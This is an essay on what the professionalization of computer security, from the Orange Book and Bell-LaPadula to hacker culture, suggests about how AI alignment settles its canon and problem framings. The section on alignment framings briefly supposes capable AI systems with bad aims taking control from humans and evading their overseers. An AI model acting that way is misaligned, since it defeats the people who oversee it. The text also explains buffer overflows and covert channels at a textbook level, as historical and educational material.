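# What the professionalization of computer security suggests about how AI alignment forms its canon

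## What are a profession, a canon and a problem framing?

Computer security grew out of military research and hobbyist hacking, and over roughly half a century it acquired degrees, certificates and official lists of what practitioners should know. AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is a much younger field. The phrase dates from about 2016, and the people who work on alignment are still settling what newcomers read and which problems they learn to see. Security went through that stage decades ago, so its history is some evidence of how a field's early choices turn out.

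### The two fields, and why people compare them

Computer security, or cyber security, is the protection of computer systems, the data on them and the services they provide against unauthorised access, harm or misuse. *Introduction to CyBOK Knowledge Area* (Martin, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) takes this definition from the British government's security strategy. The definition covers accidents as well as malice, but the paper focuses on adversaries, their goals and their capabilities. For example, a smartcard's designer may choose a cipher that nobody can break mathematically, but an attacker may still recover the key by measuring the power the card's processor draws as it handles each bit of the key. Martin and colleagues trace such failures to abstraction. Engineers work with simplified models of a computer because nobody can hold every detail in mind, and attackers can exploit the details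 those models leave out.

Alignment does not start with an adversary of that kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, with most current work on behaviour. This is difficult because developers do not write out a modern AI system's conduct line by line. They train it against a measure of success, and a system can do well on the measure without doing what anyone wanted. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) notes that recommender systems may maximise clicks as their designers wished while working against truthfulness or social cohesion. Alignment is one part of AI safety, the wider study of how to prevent harm from AI. *AI Safety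 vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes to keep "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for defence against malicious people, though many writers use the two words interchangeably.

People compare security with alignment because both study systems that may fail in ways their builders did not foresee. Security people call the habit of looking for such failures the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier contrasted this habit of asking how to make things fail with ordinary engineering, which is about making them work. His example is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, which people paint on their valuables as proof of ownership. Schneier's idea was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police. *AI safety mindset*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, applies the habit to AI because, just as security engineers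 face intelligent people who hunt for any flaw, AI developers may one day face a system smarter than its makers that finds unforeseen ways to reach whatever it is optimising for. But burglars exist whether or not anyone builds a lock, whereas AI developers build the system themselves and hope to build one that never becomes an opponent.

Others have borrowed more specific ideas from security. *Security Mindset*, an online essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, argues that a system has only the security features someone deliberately designed into it, and that alignment will not happen by accident either. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) adopts several defensive techniques: overlapping layers of protection, constant updating, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and trusting no user or component by default. These lessons are about systems,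 not about how security chose what to teach its people. Even the technical borrowing has been limited. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, rated computer security among the best case studies for alignment but had seen little writing that connected the two.

### Professions and credentials

Professionalization is the process by which an occupation acquires tests, training, ethical rules and recognised standing. For computer security the most careful discussion is the National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), the work of an American expert committee that judged cybersecurity too broad to treat as a single profession. One of its chapters, the National Academies' *Approaches to Professionalization*, lists six mechanisms that mark out a professional:

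1. passing a test of knowledge or performance;
2. completing a course of study in the intellectual basis of the work;
3. a sustained apprenticeship or period of mentored experience;
4. continuing education;
5. a licence from a formal authority;
6. ethical standards that somebody enforces, if need be by expelling the offender.

The list came from a speaker's remarks at one of the committee's workshops, and the committee used it as one possible working definition. A field with all six is almost certainly a profession, but a field can have only some of them. In 2013, cybersecurity had examinations, degrees and codes of ethics but no general licence. The committee thought it was too early for one. A licensed civil engineer who approves a bridge can say with some certainty that it will stand under given conditions, but nobody could yet say with similar certainty that software would withstand an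 attack.

NIST's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce* (2013), a set of slides from the US standards agency, uses a narrower definition, in which an occupation becomes a profession through formal qualifications, regulators who can admit and discipline members, and "some degree of monopoly rights". The National Academies treat monopoly as one of several goals that people may have in professionalizing, alongside better work, public trust, legal compliance and higher status. The difference matters for alignment because the field could acquire courses, mentors and shared standards long before anyone had the power to exclude outsiders. That could count as partial professionalization under the six mechanisms, but it would not be professionalization under the narrower definition.

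A credential is a certificate, degree, title or licence that attests to a person's competence. A certificate, as the National Academies use the term, shows that someone learned the content of a particular course, and it generally lasts for life. A certification comes from an authorised body and is based on a study of what predicts success in a job. It expires unless the holder renews it, and the body can withdraw it for an ethical breach or a lack of knowledge. The best-known certification in security is the Certified Information Systems Security Professional, or CISSP. A licence is the most restrictive credential, because the government forbids people to practise without one.

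According to the National Academies, one goal of professionalization, often unstated, is to give members a shared set of values, culture, ethos and mindset. Members who share a mindset work together more easily, but they are also likely to overlook the same things, so it matters which values and ways of thinking they share.

### Canon, body of knowledge and curriculum

The word "canon" comes from the study of literature. *Why Is Classical Theory Classical?* (Connell, 1997) applies it to sociology, where it means "a privileged set of texts" whose interpretation and reinterpretation defines the field. In a technical field, the canon is the works, concepts and problems that members expect each other to know, even if nobody has listed them. A good way to identify it is to note what conference speakers don't explain.

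Two of Connell's observations about sociology's canon also apply here. First, the classics affect not only what students read but also what counts as sociological theory, which theoretical language sociologists use, and which problems seem most worth discussing. Second, later generations put the canon together. When the American sociologist Lester Ward listed 37 notable contributors to the new science in 1897, he included neither Karl Marx nor Max Weber, and Émile Durkheim's *Rules of Sociological Method* became required reading only half a century after its publication. But Connell also notes that most quantitative research in sociology goes ahead without reference to the classics, so a canon can influence teaching much more than research.

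A body of knowledge is an official written list of what practitioners of an occupation should know. The Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), introduced by Martin and colleagues, divides security into 21 areas under five headings, from cryptography and network security to law and human factors. Its compilers set out to map what was already in textbooks, research papers and standards, and they say they did not aim to innovate or constrain. They concede that some of the structure is relatively arbitrary, but they consider a shared vocabulary and an agreed map of concepts crucial to the discipline's development. They expect schools, universities and trainers to build programmes on CyBOK, which will have some effect on what those programmes teach, whatever the compilers intended.

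A curriculum is what a particular course teaches, in a particular order, in the time available. No introductory course could cover 21 areas properly, so somebody has to decide what to teach first and what to leave out. A curriculum is the easiest of the three to change, because a teacher can rewrite one in an afternoon. Changing an official body of knowledge takes a committee. Nobody is in charge of a canon, and it changes only when enough members of the field stop expecting one another to know the old works. In a field with no official list and few textbooks, though, a popular introductory course may serve as all three.

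### What a problem framing does

A problem framing is a way of stating what the problem is, and it determines what counts as a solution. For example, an air force and a bank may both ask for security, but the air force wants to keep secrets from users who lack the clearance to see them, while the bank wants to stop anyone from improperly altering its records.

The air force's request leads to a system that controls where information may flow. Each file has a label, such as Secret or Top Secret, and each user has a clearance. The system lets a file move from a Secret store to a Top Secret one, but not the reverse. It succeeds if no secret can leak to a lower level, even when a user or program tries to leak it.

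The air force's system would do little for the bank, whose main worry is its own staff. Clerks must see the accounts to do their jobs, so the bank can't protect the accounts by hiding them, and an embezzling clerk with the right clearance could carry on as before. Banks rely instead on bookkeeping rules that are centuries old. Every debit to one account must match a credit to another, so that a clerk can move money within the bank but cannot create it. Two people must typically authorise large transfers. Staff must also take regular holidays, during which they have no access to the systems, and this may expose a fraud that needs daily attention.

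Security people now call the first aim confidentiality and the second integrity. The international standard that Martin and colleagues cite defines information security as preserving both, together with availability, which means that the system is there when its users need it. The difference between the first two aims is easy to see for someone who knows these terms, but much less so for a student whose textbook, exercises and exam all treat security as keeping secrets. That student could do excellent work on the air force's problem without ever noticing that the bank's problem was different.

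Alignment has rival framings too, and Jha and colleagues distinguish three. In the first, an AI system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks people give it. The second considers the system in its social setting and calls it misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. The third comes from worries that very capable future systems might take control from humans, and it calls a system misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. These framings can conflict. A language model that invents fewer falsehoods is better at its tasks, but someone who fears a takeover may object that the same work makes the system more competent, and that without specific countermeasures a more competent system with bad aims would be better at evading its overseers. The two sides disagree about whether the danger comes from systems that do their tasks badly or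 from capable systems that pursue the wrong aims. A course that teaches "alignment" under one of these framings takes a side in that dispute, perhaps without the teacher or the students noticing.

### Obsolescence, ossification and lock-in

*Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, the concluding chapter of the National Academies' 2013 report, names two ways that standards for what people should know can go wrong over time. Obsolescence means that a standard is out of date by the time people agree on it, because agreement is slow and both the technology and the attackers change in the meantime. Ossification means that a fixed standard, even an up-to-date one, stops people from developing their knowledge further, as when someone passes a certification exam and has no reason to learn anything that was not on it.

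The committee's remedies are to test fundamental concepts wherever possible, divide the field into narrower specialities, update content quickly, and make people requalify. Testing fundamentals protects well against obsolescence because they change more slowly than tools do. It helps less when the framing is wrong. For example, the idea that security means controlling the flow of secrets looks like a fundamental to a student who is taught it, and frequent updates to the rest of the syllabus would leave it in place.

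That third kind of trouble is lock-in, in which an early choice persists because others have built on it, even when a better one is available. Economists have modelled how lock-in arises, but scholars dispute how common it is. In a field of knowledge, the early choice might be a definition. Teachers write courses around it, examiners set questions on it, employers ask for people who passed, and researchers compare results on tests that assume it. Anyone who wants a different definition then has to persuade all of these groups to change, and each has reason to wait for the others. Even if everyone involved knows of the better option, they may still find it too difficult to switch alone.

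Security's history raises three questions for alignment. The first is what security gained and lost by professionalizing, and how much of the loss came from exams and official lists rather than from a framing that preceded them. The second is whether the courses that now introduce people to alignment fix particular framings before anyone has good grounds to choose among them. The National Academies hold that an occupation should professionalize only once it has a stable, though not necessarily static, common body of knowledge, and alignment, whose name has three competing meanings, is some way from that. Yet newcomers have to start somewhere, and a course with no framing would be hard to teach. Much therefore depends on the third question, how fields revise their canons once they have them, because an early mistake does far less harm in a field that can correct it.

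## How did military research give security its first canon, and why did that canon fail?

Security's first canon grew out of the American military's need, in the 1960s, to keep secrets at different classification levels apart on a computer that many people were using at once. By about 1980 most researchers agreed on a mechanism for doing this, a mathematical definition of success, and the need for proof. A decade later that agreement had largely broken down, as MacKenzie and Pottinger found in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), a history that draws on interviews with the people involved.

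### Time-sharing and the 1967 session

Early computers mostly ran one job at a time. A user handed in a deck of punched cards and came back later for the output, and an organisation could protect its data by locking the computer room and vetting the staff. Time-sharing, which spread during the 1960s, let several people use one machine at the same time from terminals in other rooms or buildings. It saved programmers hours of waiting, but it also put different users' data in main memory at the same time, and the operators could no longer see who was doing what.

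At first, few people minded when users subverted the operating system. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls joining the System Development Corporation, a California research company funded mainly by the government, as a trainee in 1965. Schaefer and a couple of colleagues wrote a program called CANCER that took over the operating system and moved other people's work around to make room for their own. It sometimes crashed the machine, which annoyed the other users, but nobody treated it as an attack.

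The armed services had to take security more seriously, and in 1967 they began to say so in public. Willis Ware, a senior computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, opened a special session on computer security at that year's Spring Joint Computer Conference. The main speaker, Bernard Peters, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the then highly secretive agency that makes and breaks codes for the US government. Peters told the audience to treat every program as hostile. Commercial systems could already stop one program from overwriting another's memory but not from reading it, and reading is enough to expose a secret. Peters wanted the operating system to enforce security, a responsible authority to approve it, and its critical part to be small enough to test thoroughly. Peters thought these measures would add no more than about 10 per cent to the cost of an operating system.

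### The Ware and Anderson reports

That same year a defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a mainframe it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Defense Department realised it had no policy for this. Ware chaired a task force on the question. Its report of February 1970, known as the Ware report, proposed applying the rules for paper documents to computers. Every user, terminal and file would have a label (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret), and nobody could read a file above their own level. The task force also concluded that the technology of the day could not protect classified information on a machine shared with uncleared users. The report was classified Confidential, and RAND published an open edition only in 1979, so for nine years few people outside defence could read one of the field's founding texts.

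The Air Force did not like the conclusion, because it already had uses in mind. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes two. The Military Airlift Command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission, and it wanted to handle those missions on the same mainframe that its uncleared staff used. A data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data. Both needed multilevel security, which means keeping data of different secrecy levels apart on one computer whose users hold different clearances. Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a doctorate in computer science, complained that the Ware panel had listed the problems and offered almost no solutions. In 1972 he commissioned another study, led by the consultant James Anderson.

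Anderson's panel estimated that the lack of multilevel computers cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and it proposed an $8 million research programme. It had little faith in repairing existing systems. "Tiger teams", groups who attacked a system with its owner's permission, had succeeded whenever they tried to get past its controls. Schaefer, whose employer sold such attacks as a service, adds that a repaired system was usually easier to break into the next time, because the patches introduced new flaws.

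The panel therefore wanted to start again with what Schell called a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data or device. The panel required it to be tamper-proof, to check every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. The software that does this is called the security kernel, a small core between the hardware and the rest of the operating system. This design was attractive because only the kernel had to be correct. Many researchers claimed that a system would stay secure even if an enemy wrote everything outside the kernel. An early demonstration kernel by MITRE, a non-profit research company that advised the Air Force, had only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

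Lipner, who worked on the Air Force programme, later found the Anderson report "surprisingly silent" about the commercial computer industry. The panel assumed that the government would finish the research and publish specifications, and that manufacturers would build secure computers to meet them. It did not consider that a manufacturer with thousands of other customers might decline.

### Bell and LaPadula's two rules

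A kernel that checks every access needs a rule to check it against. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, both at MITRE, worked out the most influential one between 1972 and 1976. Number the secrecy levels from 0 for Unclassified to 3 for Top Secret. Write L(s) for the level of a subject, meaning a user or a program that runs on the user's behalf, and L(o) for the level of an object such as a file. The model then has two main rules:

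- s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o);
- s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

People usually shorten these to "no read up" and "no write down". For a user who is cleared to Secret and works at that level, L(s) = 2, and the rules give these results:

| File | L(o) | May the user read it? | May the user write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0 | Yes, since 2 ≥ 0 | No, since 0 < 2 |
| Confidential | 1 | Yes, since 2 ≥ 1 | No, since 1 < 2 |
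| Secret | 2 | Yes, since 2 ≥ 2 | Yes, since 2 ≥ 2 |
| Top Secret | 3 | No, since 2 < 3 | Yes, since 3 ≥ 2 |

The read rule is the one the Ware panel had taken from paper documents. The write rule stops even a trusted officer from editing an unclassified memo, because the program the officer uses may be a Trojan horse. Daniel Edwards, an NSA member of Anderson's panel, had given that name to a program that does its visible job while secretly doing something else. Suppose a spy has altered the officer's text editor. The editor runs with the officer's authority, so it can read Secret files. Without the write rule, it could copy them into an unclassified file for the spy to collect, without the officer knowing. The rule blocks the copy, whatever the editor contains. Bell and LaPadula worded the rule as a comparison between files, in which anything a subject can write to must be at least as highly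 classified as anything it can read at the same time.

They also proved what they called the Basic Security Theorem, which states that a system will always obey the rules if it starts in a state that obeys them and every operation keeps it in such a state. The proof is by induction, so a designer can check each kind of operation once instead of considering every possible sequence of operations. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel design that followed such a model was penetration-proof, even against clever attacks that its designers had never contemplated.

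John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory attacked that confidence in 1985 with an imaginary computer called System Z. System Z responds to any request by downgrading every user and every file to the lowest level, so L(s) = L(o) = 0 for all of them. Both rules hold, because 0 ≥ 0, yet anyone can read what used to be Top Secret. Since System Z starts in an acceptable state and each step leads to another acceptable state, it counts as secure under the theorem.

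Whether this refutes the model is disputed, and MacKenzie and Pottinger leave the matter open. A defender can answer that no sensible designer would let a computer relabel secrets on request, and that adding a rule against changing labels would exclude System Z. But the same inductive argument works for any property that holds at the start and that each step preserves, even a useless one. So the theorem shows that a system will continue to meet its definition of security, but not that the definition is good.

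Engineers had already run into more practical problems. A program that manages a shared printer has to read Top Secret files and also write unclassified ones to an ordinary printer's queue, so it must break the write rule. Designers exempted such programs, which they called trusted subjects, and then had to show separately that each one could be trusted.

Covert channels were harder to deal with. Suppose a Top Secret program and an uncleared program can both open the same unclassified file, and the computer, like most, blocks changes to a file while somebody is reading it. The Top Secret program can send a 1 by opening the file and a 0 by leaving it alone. The uncleared program keeps trying to write to the file and records when it fails. This leaks a secret one bit at a time, although neither program has broken either rule. Developers found they could not close every such channel without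 badly slowing the machine for honest users, so they settled for making the channels slow. According to Schaefer, this was one reason researchers stopped calling their systems "secure" and began to call them "trusted".

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of the research institute SRI proposed a model called noninterference, which dealt with covert channels directly. It holds that one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the other can see. The leak through the shared file fails this test because the Top Secret program's reading makes the uncleared program's writes visibly fail. Critics replied that noninterference made systems even more rigid than Bell and LaPadula's rules, which were already hard to use. By the time Honeywell first used noninterference in a real system, the government had based an official standard on the older model.

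### The Orange Book

An attempt to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT and Honeywell, around a security kernel ended in 1976 when the Air Force cut off most of the project's funding. Stephen Walker, who ran computer security research for the Defense Department, then shifted the government's strategy from paying contractors for special systems to publishing criteria that manufacturers would build ordinary commercial products to meet. A government centre would evaluate the products without charge. Walker wanted the centre to be open with industry and suggested putting it in a civilian agency, until the NSA's director pounded on a desk and threatened to go to the President. The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981 and evaluated products, while people were certified by a separate route.

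In August 1983 the centre published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for its bright orange cover. It sorted products into classes from D, the lowest, to A1, and each class included all the requirements of the one below. A report from MITRE had proposed letting each product's developer choose the requirements from a menu. The centre instead adopted the simple ranking favoured by Schell, who argued that procurement officers knew how to buy things but could not compare security designs.

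A May 1982 draft named an existing or planned system as an example for nearly every class. The table lists these examples beside the number of product evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, totaled from Lipner's year-by-year record.

| Class | Main addition to the class below | Example in the 1982 draft | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that fail to reach C1 | None | None listed |
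| C1 | Users log in and decide who may use their files | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | A log that shows which individual did what | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels, with access rules that follow them | Honeywell's GCOS, with security added | 28 |
| B2 | Labels on everything users can reach, a formal security model, limits on covert channels | Multics | 6 |
| B3 | A protection mechanism that meets the reference monitor's requirements | The kernel-based Multics that nobody finished | 5 |
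| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design fits the model | Honeywell's SCOMP and three other projects | 4 |

The centre expected manufacturers to bring their current products up to C2, add secrecy labels to reach B1, and then move on to B2 and above, which its staff considered the real work. The staff nicknamed B1 "training wheels". They assumed that secrecy labels were the right answer and that customers everywhere would pay for them.

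Even the top class, A1, required less than the researchers had once hoped. An A1 product needed a proof that its design matched the security model, but not that its code matched the design. The 1982 draft had included a higher class, A2, which required proof down to the code. The centre removed A2 in January 1983 because nobody could produce such a proof. On one early project, highly trained specialists had verified perhaps two to six lines of code per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such people. At the faster rate, one specialist would have needed more than thirty years to verify a kernel of 50,000 lines.

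The compromise had critics. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who built one of the main theorem-proving programs, wrote in 1985 that a program with only a verified design was "unworthy of trust", and they called the official standards nonsense. Peter Neumann of SRI defended proofs of design. He argued that nobody could prove a whole system before its maker was three or four versions ahead, and that a proof about code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong. On this view, the purpose of attempting a proof was to find design mistakes early.

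### Why manufacturers did not climb

Of the 76 evaluations in Lipner's record, 15 were at class B2 or above, and those 15 include some products more than once. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or above. The centre had by then lowered its target, adopting the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 government policy required agencies with national security information to use C2 products, which had no secrecy labels.

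Slow and unpredictable evaluation was part of the trouble. RACF, the draft's example of C2, received only a C1 in 1984. Lipner remembers that it fell short because it failed to make sure that new files contained nothing left over from deleted ones, while Schaefer remembers the reason as customers being able to switch off the log. Schaefer also thinks that one of the draft's A1 examples would have received a D, because its kernel could not distinguish between people who shared a virtual machine. The draft's authors believed they had written precisely, but they often disagreed when evaluators asked them what a phrase meant.

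The evaluators therefore began to issue formal interpretations, which they treated like case law. Each interpretation took weeks to years and usually added a requirement, which people called criteria creep. Meanwhile, manufacturers did not know what to build. Some products were obsolete before they were graded, and some manufacturers gave up because their hardware had gone out of date before they could get a grade. Blacker, a set of devices to secure the Defense Department's data network, took five years to evaluate and received its A1 grade in 1991.

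The centre could have repaired the text, but its managers allowed no changes after August 1983, less than three years after the centre opened. They wanted the Orange Book to become a binding Defense Department standard, which it did in December 1985. This required the agreement of every service and agency, and reopening the wording would have delayed it. This small-scale lock-in left the staff defending criteria they knew to be flawed, which Schaefer, then the centre's chief scientist, describes as a "painful and bitter pill".

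Slow evaluation cannot be the whole explanation, because the few products that earned the top grade, A1, found hardly any buyers. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 units of SCOMP, the first A1 product, and never broke even. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 grade would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with a B3. Honeywell dropped the formal proofs and aimed for B3.

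The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began developing a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981, had a prototype running in 1984, and started full trials at customers' sites in late 1989. The developers were confident of an A1 rating. By then, however, the VAX model that the kernel ran on was old and slow, the kernel could not connect to an Ethernet network, export controls would have hindered sales even to NATO allies, and customers were replacing shared machines with workstations. DEC cancelled the product in 1990 without selling one. Steven Lipner, the historian of the Orange Book, was the manager responsible for the decision, and he judged that cancelling was better business than selling at a loss.

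MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proof and evaluation made secure products late and expensive, so buyers chose newer and cheaper ones, and low sales raised the price of secure products further. Even government agencies did this, asking for strong security in a call for bids and then waiving the requirement.

The market problem stemmed from research that had framed security mainly as protecting secrets. Commercial buyers were supposed to enlarge the market, but banks and most other businesses had no clearances or secrecy levels, so classes B and A were largely irrelevant to them. Banks cared about the integrity of their records, which the two rules do little to protect. The write rule allows a subject at level 0 to write to a file at level 3, because 3 ≥ 0. This doesn't help a spy read the file, but it could let a dishonest clerk change a balance. The researchers knew about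 integrity. MITRE had modelled it in the early 1970s, and the draft design of SRI's *Provably Secure Operating System* covered it too. It never became as prominent as secrecy because the research's funders were worried about secrets.

The framing did not suit all military users either. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a message system based on Bell and LaPadula's model and found it, in Lipner's summary, almost unusable. Users of an earlier military system, ADEPT-50, had a similar problem in the late 1960s. Each new file took on the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, and only people permitted to read all of those files could read the new one, so before long nobody else could open it. Schaefer admits that nobody could persuade most of the centre's own managers to use any of the products it had approved. Secrecy labels reportedly did work for the Pentagon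 data centre whose needs had helped start the research, where two groups with different clearances shared one machine for a limited purpose. They worked much less well for people who exchanged messages all day.

Networks then changed the problem, because the canon assumed a single large computer with one kernel that could check everything. On a network, the developers of Blacker often could not tell what should count as a subject or an object, and they had to go back to first principles. The centre published an extra volume that applied the Orange Book to networks, although Schaefer and others objected that nobody yet knew enough to write one. By the mid-1990s, security people faced many different problems and no longer had a model that most of them agreed on.

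### Was the effort wasted?

Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good. In Lipner's view, it drew researchers, and to some extent manufacturers, into "blind alleys", including secrecy labels and their mathematical models, excessive documentation, and access controls that no customer ever used. Lipner is not neutral, having dealt with the evaluators as a manager at a manufacturer and cancelled one of the most ambitious A1 products. But Lipner had also sat on Anderson's panel, reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, and written one of the few papers on how businesses might use secrecy labels, so the verdict is partly a criticism of Lipner's own early work. The sales figures and the record of evaluations also support it.

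The military effort did produce some useful results. Most big manufacturers put their operating systems through C2 evaluation, and the features it required, such as individual accounts and logs of who did what, are now ordinary. Manufacturers also hired security staff, and military money paid for some of the first practical theorem-proving programs, which computer scientists later used for other purposes. Lipner grants that the Orange Book raised the general standard, but leaves open whether manufacturers would have added the same features anyway.

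Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, blames slow evaluations and a shortage of trained people more than the ideas. About twenty years after the book's publication, he observed that almost nothing on sale offered protection equal to Multics at B2, and that companies were selling enormous, untested systems and covering the holes with virus scanners and patches. He has a point, since weak sales do not show that a protection was technically bad. But the Navy's message experiment does count against the ideas, because its users had strong reasons to want secrecy and still could not work with the system.

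European governments meanwhile wrote their own criteria, which rejected the Orange Book's single scale. That scale tied the number of security features to the strength of the evidence that they worked, so it had no rating for a simple device with very strong evidence. The international Common Criteria, which replaced both the American and the European schemes in 1999, mostly separate features from evidence and let buyers set out their needs in a "protection profile". Schaefer calls the result swollen and confusing, and thinks the old scale was better for buyers who are not experts.

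The Common Criteria kept the detailed product examinations and heavy paperwork, and ran into some of the same problems. In the late 1990s, independent hackers began to show that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. The member countries eventually decided that the detailed examinations brought no benefit and switched to narrow tests of particular features. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's main purpose, was not worth the cost. By then seventeen countries were carrying out evaluations under the Common Criteria and nine more accepted the results. Lipner thinks this cooperation may yet prove to be the Orange Book's most valuable legacy.

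### The return of formal verification

Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is one part of the old canon that has recently come back. Manufacturers had given it up largely because it cost too much, and it remained expensive for a long time. The correctness proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), by the developers of Dafny, a programming language for verified software.

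Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this. A language model can write the long and tedious proof scripts, and its mistakes do little harm because a small, separately verified program rejects invalid proofs and the model tries again. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the size of the effort. Eight days later the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on the x86 processors that most PCs and servers use. Leip (2026), in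 *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first of its kind.

These proofs go further than A1 did because they cover the compiled program that the processor runs. A 1979 MITRE plan, from which the Orange Book developed, reserved the analysis of compiled code for its highest level and described the confidence that level would give as "only imaginable from today's technology". The cost that defeated Honeywell and DEC is therefore no longer a general argument against proof.

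Bell and LaPadula's followers wanted to prove that no secret could flow downwards, whereas Claude's proofs show that a program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 entry points that the libraries' developers use for testing, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor and of Linux. Attackers often break into computers through memory errors, and businesses suffer from these errors as much as armies do, so this kind of proof has a far wider market than secrecy labels had.

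System Z remains relevant to formal verification today. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and on what assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs. For example, a banking program that never crashes may still let one clerk approve a transfer that should need two, and no proof will reveal this unless the specification includes the two-person rule.

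## How did hobbyist hackers become accepted experts?

While evaluators graded operating systems against the Orange Book, other people were learning computer security by breaking into computers, often illegally and seldom for pay. Around 1990 many security professionals wanted no contact with these hackers. By the early 2000s technology companies were eager to hire them, and hackers had changed what the field expected its members to know.

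The main history of this change is Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), which draws on dozens of interviews and on archives from the 1990s. Goerzen and Coleman argue that hackers gained acceptance by making the open publication of security flaws a respectable kind of research, and by remaking their image through journalists, publicity stunts and a new vocabulary. Adam Shostack, who was present for much of it, thinks the account captures the period well. His one correction, in a blog post also called *Wearing Many Hats*, is that the cypherpunks, activists who promoted encryption and overlapped with the hackers, were already working against government surveillance in the mid-1990s, earlier than the history implies.

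### Security professionals and hackers around 1990

In 1989 a hacker magazine asked Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at DEC, for an interview. Denning accepted, hoping to discourage readers from breaking into systems, but was surprised when the editor asked about privacy and the NSA's role in cryptography. Denning then talked with nine hackers aged 17 to 28. In *Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems*, Denning (1990) told a national security conference that they worked in groups, specialised, wrote up what they learned and taught one another. They had set up "a private system of education", while one student's high school offered nothing beyond elementary programming. Denning advised the profession to work with hackers. Denning acknowledged that the study was informal, and hackers willing to talk to a security researcher may have been better behaved than most.

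Few professionals took the advice at first. Taylor (1997), in *Paul Taylor's Forthcoming "Hacker" Book*, drew on interviews from 1989 to 1993 and found that open or thinly veiled hostility was much more common than cooperation. Eugene Spafford, a computer security professor, compared employing a hacker to making an arsonist the fire chief. Another interviewee, who had 36 years in the business and had had very little contact with hackers, said there should be none. Professor Herschberg of Delft replied that such moral language let the owners of badly protected systems blame the intruder for their own neglect.

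Taylor saw this as a new occupation defining itself by the people it kept out. But the professionals also had practical grievances. Administrators had to clean up after break-ins, and some argued that nobody would need such expensive protection without hackers. That argument is stronger against teenagers who broke in for fun than against thieves and spies, who would have wanted the data anyway.

### The hacker curriculum

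Hackers knew things that computer science courses left out. While preparing a security course, Sergey Bratus of Dartmouth College found that the standard curriculum omitted most of the background students needed to understand modern attacks, or confined it to footnotes. When the list of recommended books grew past ten, Bratus turned to *Phrack*, an electronic magazine that hackers started in 1985.

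*Phrack*'s best-known article, "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", appeared in 1996 under the name Aleph One and explains an attack called a buffer overflow. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name and copies in whatever the user types without checking its length. Anything after the 64th byte spills into the memory beyond, where the computer stores a return address, the location of the next instruction to run when the current routine ends. An attacker can therefore type a "name" that contains instructions, followed by bytes that replace the return address with the location of those instructions. The processor then runs them with all of the program's privileges.

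Programmers who know only their programming language have no reason to expect this, because return addresses are not part of the language. Bratus (2008), in *What hackers learn that the rest of us don't*, blames the way programmers learn. Employers and teachers reward them for following standard recipes and trusting the documentation. Teachers are short of time, so they supply simplified software libraries, or even imaginary hardware, to spare students the awkward cases. Hackers look for those cases and check whether the documentation is true.

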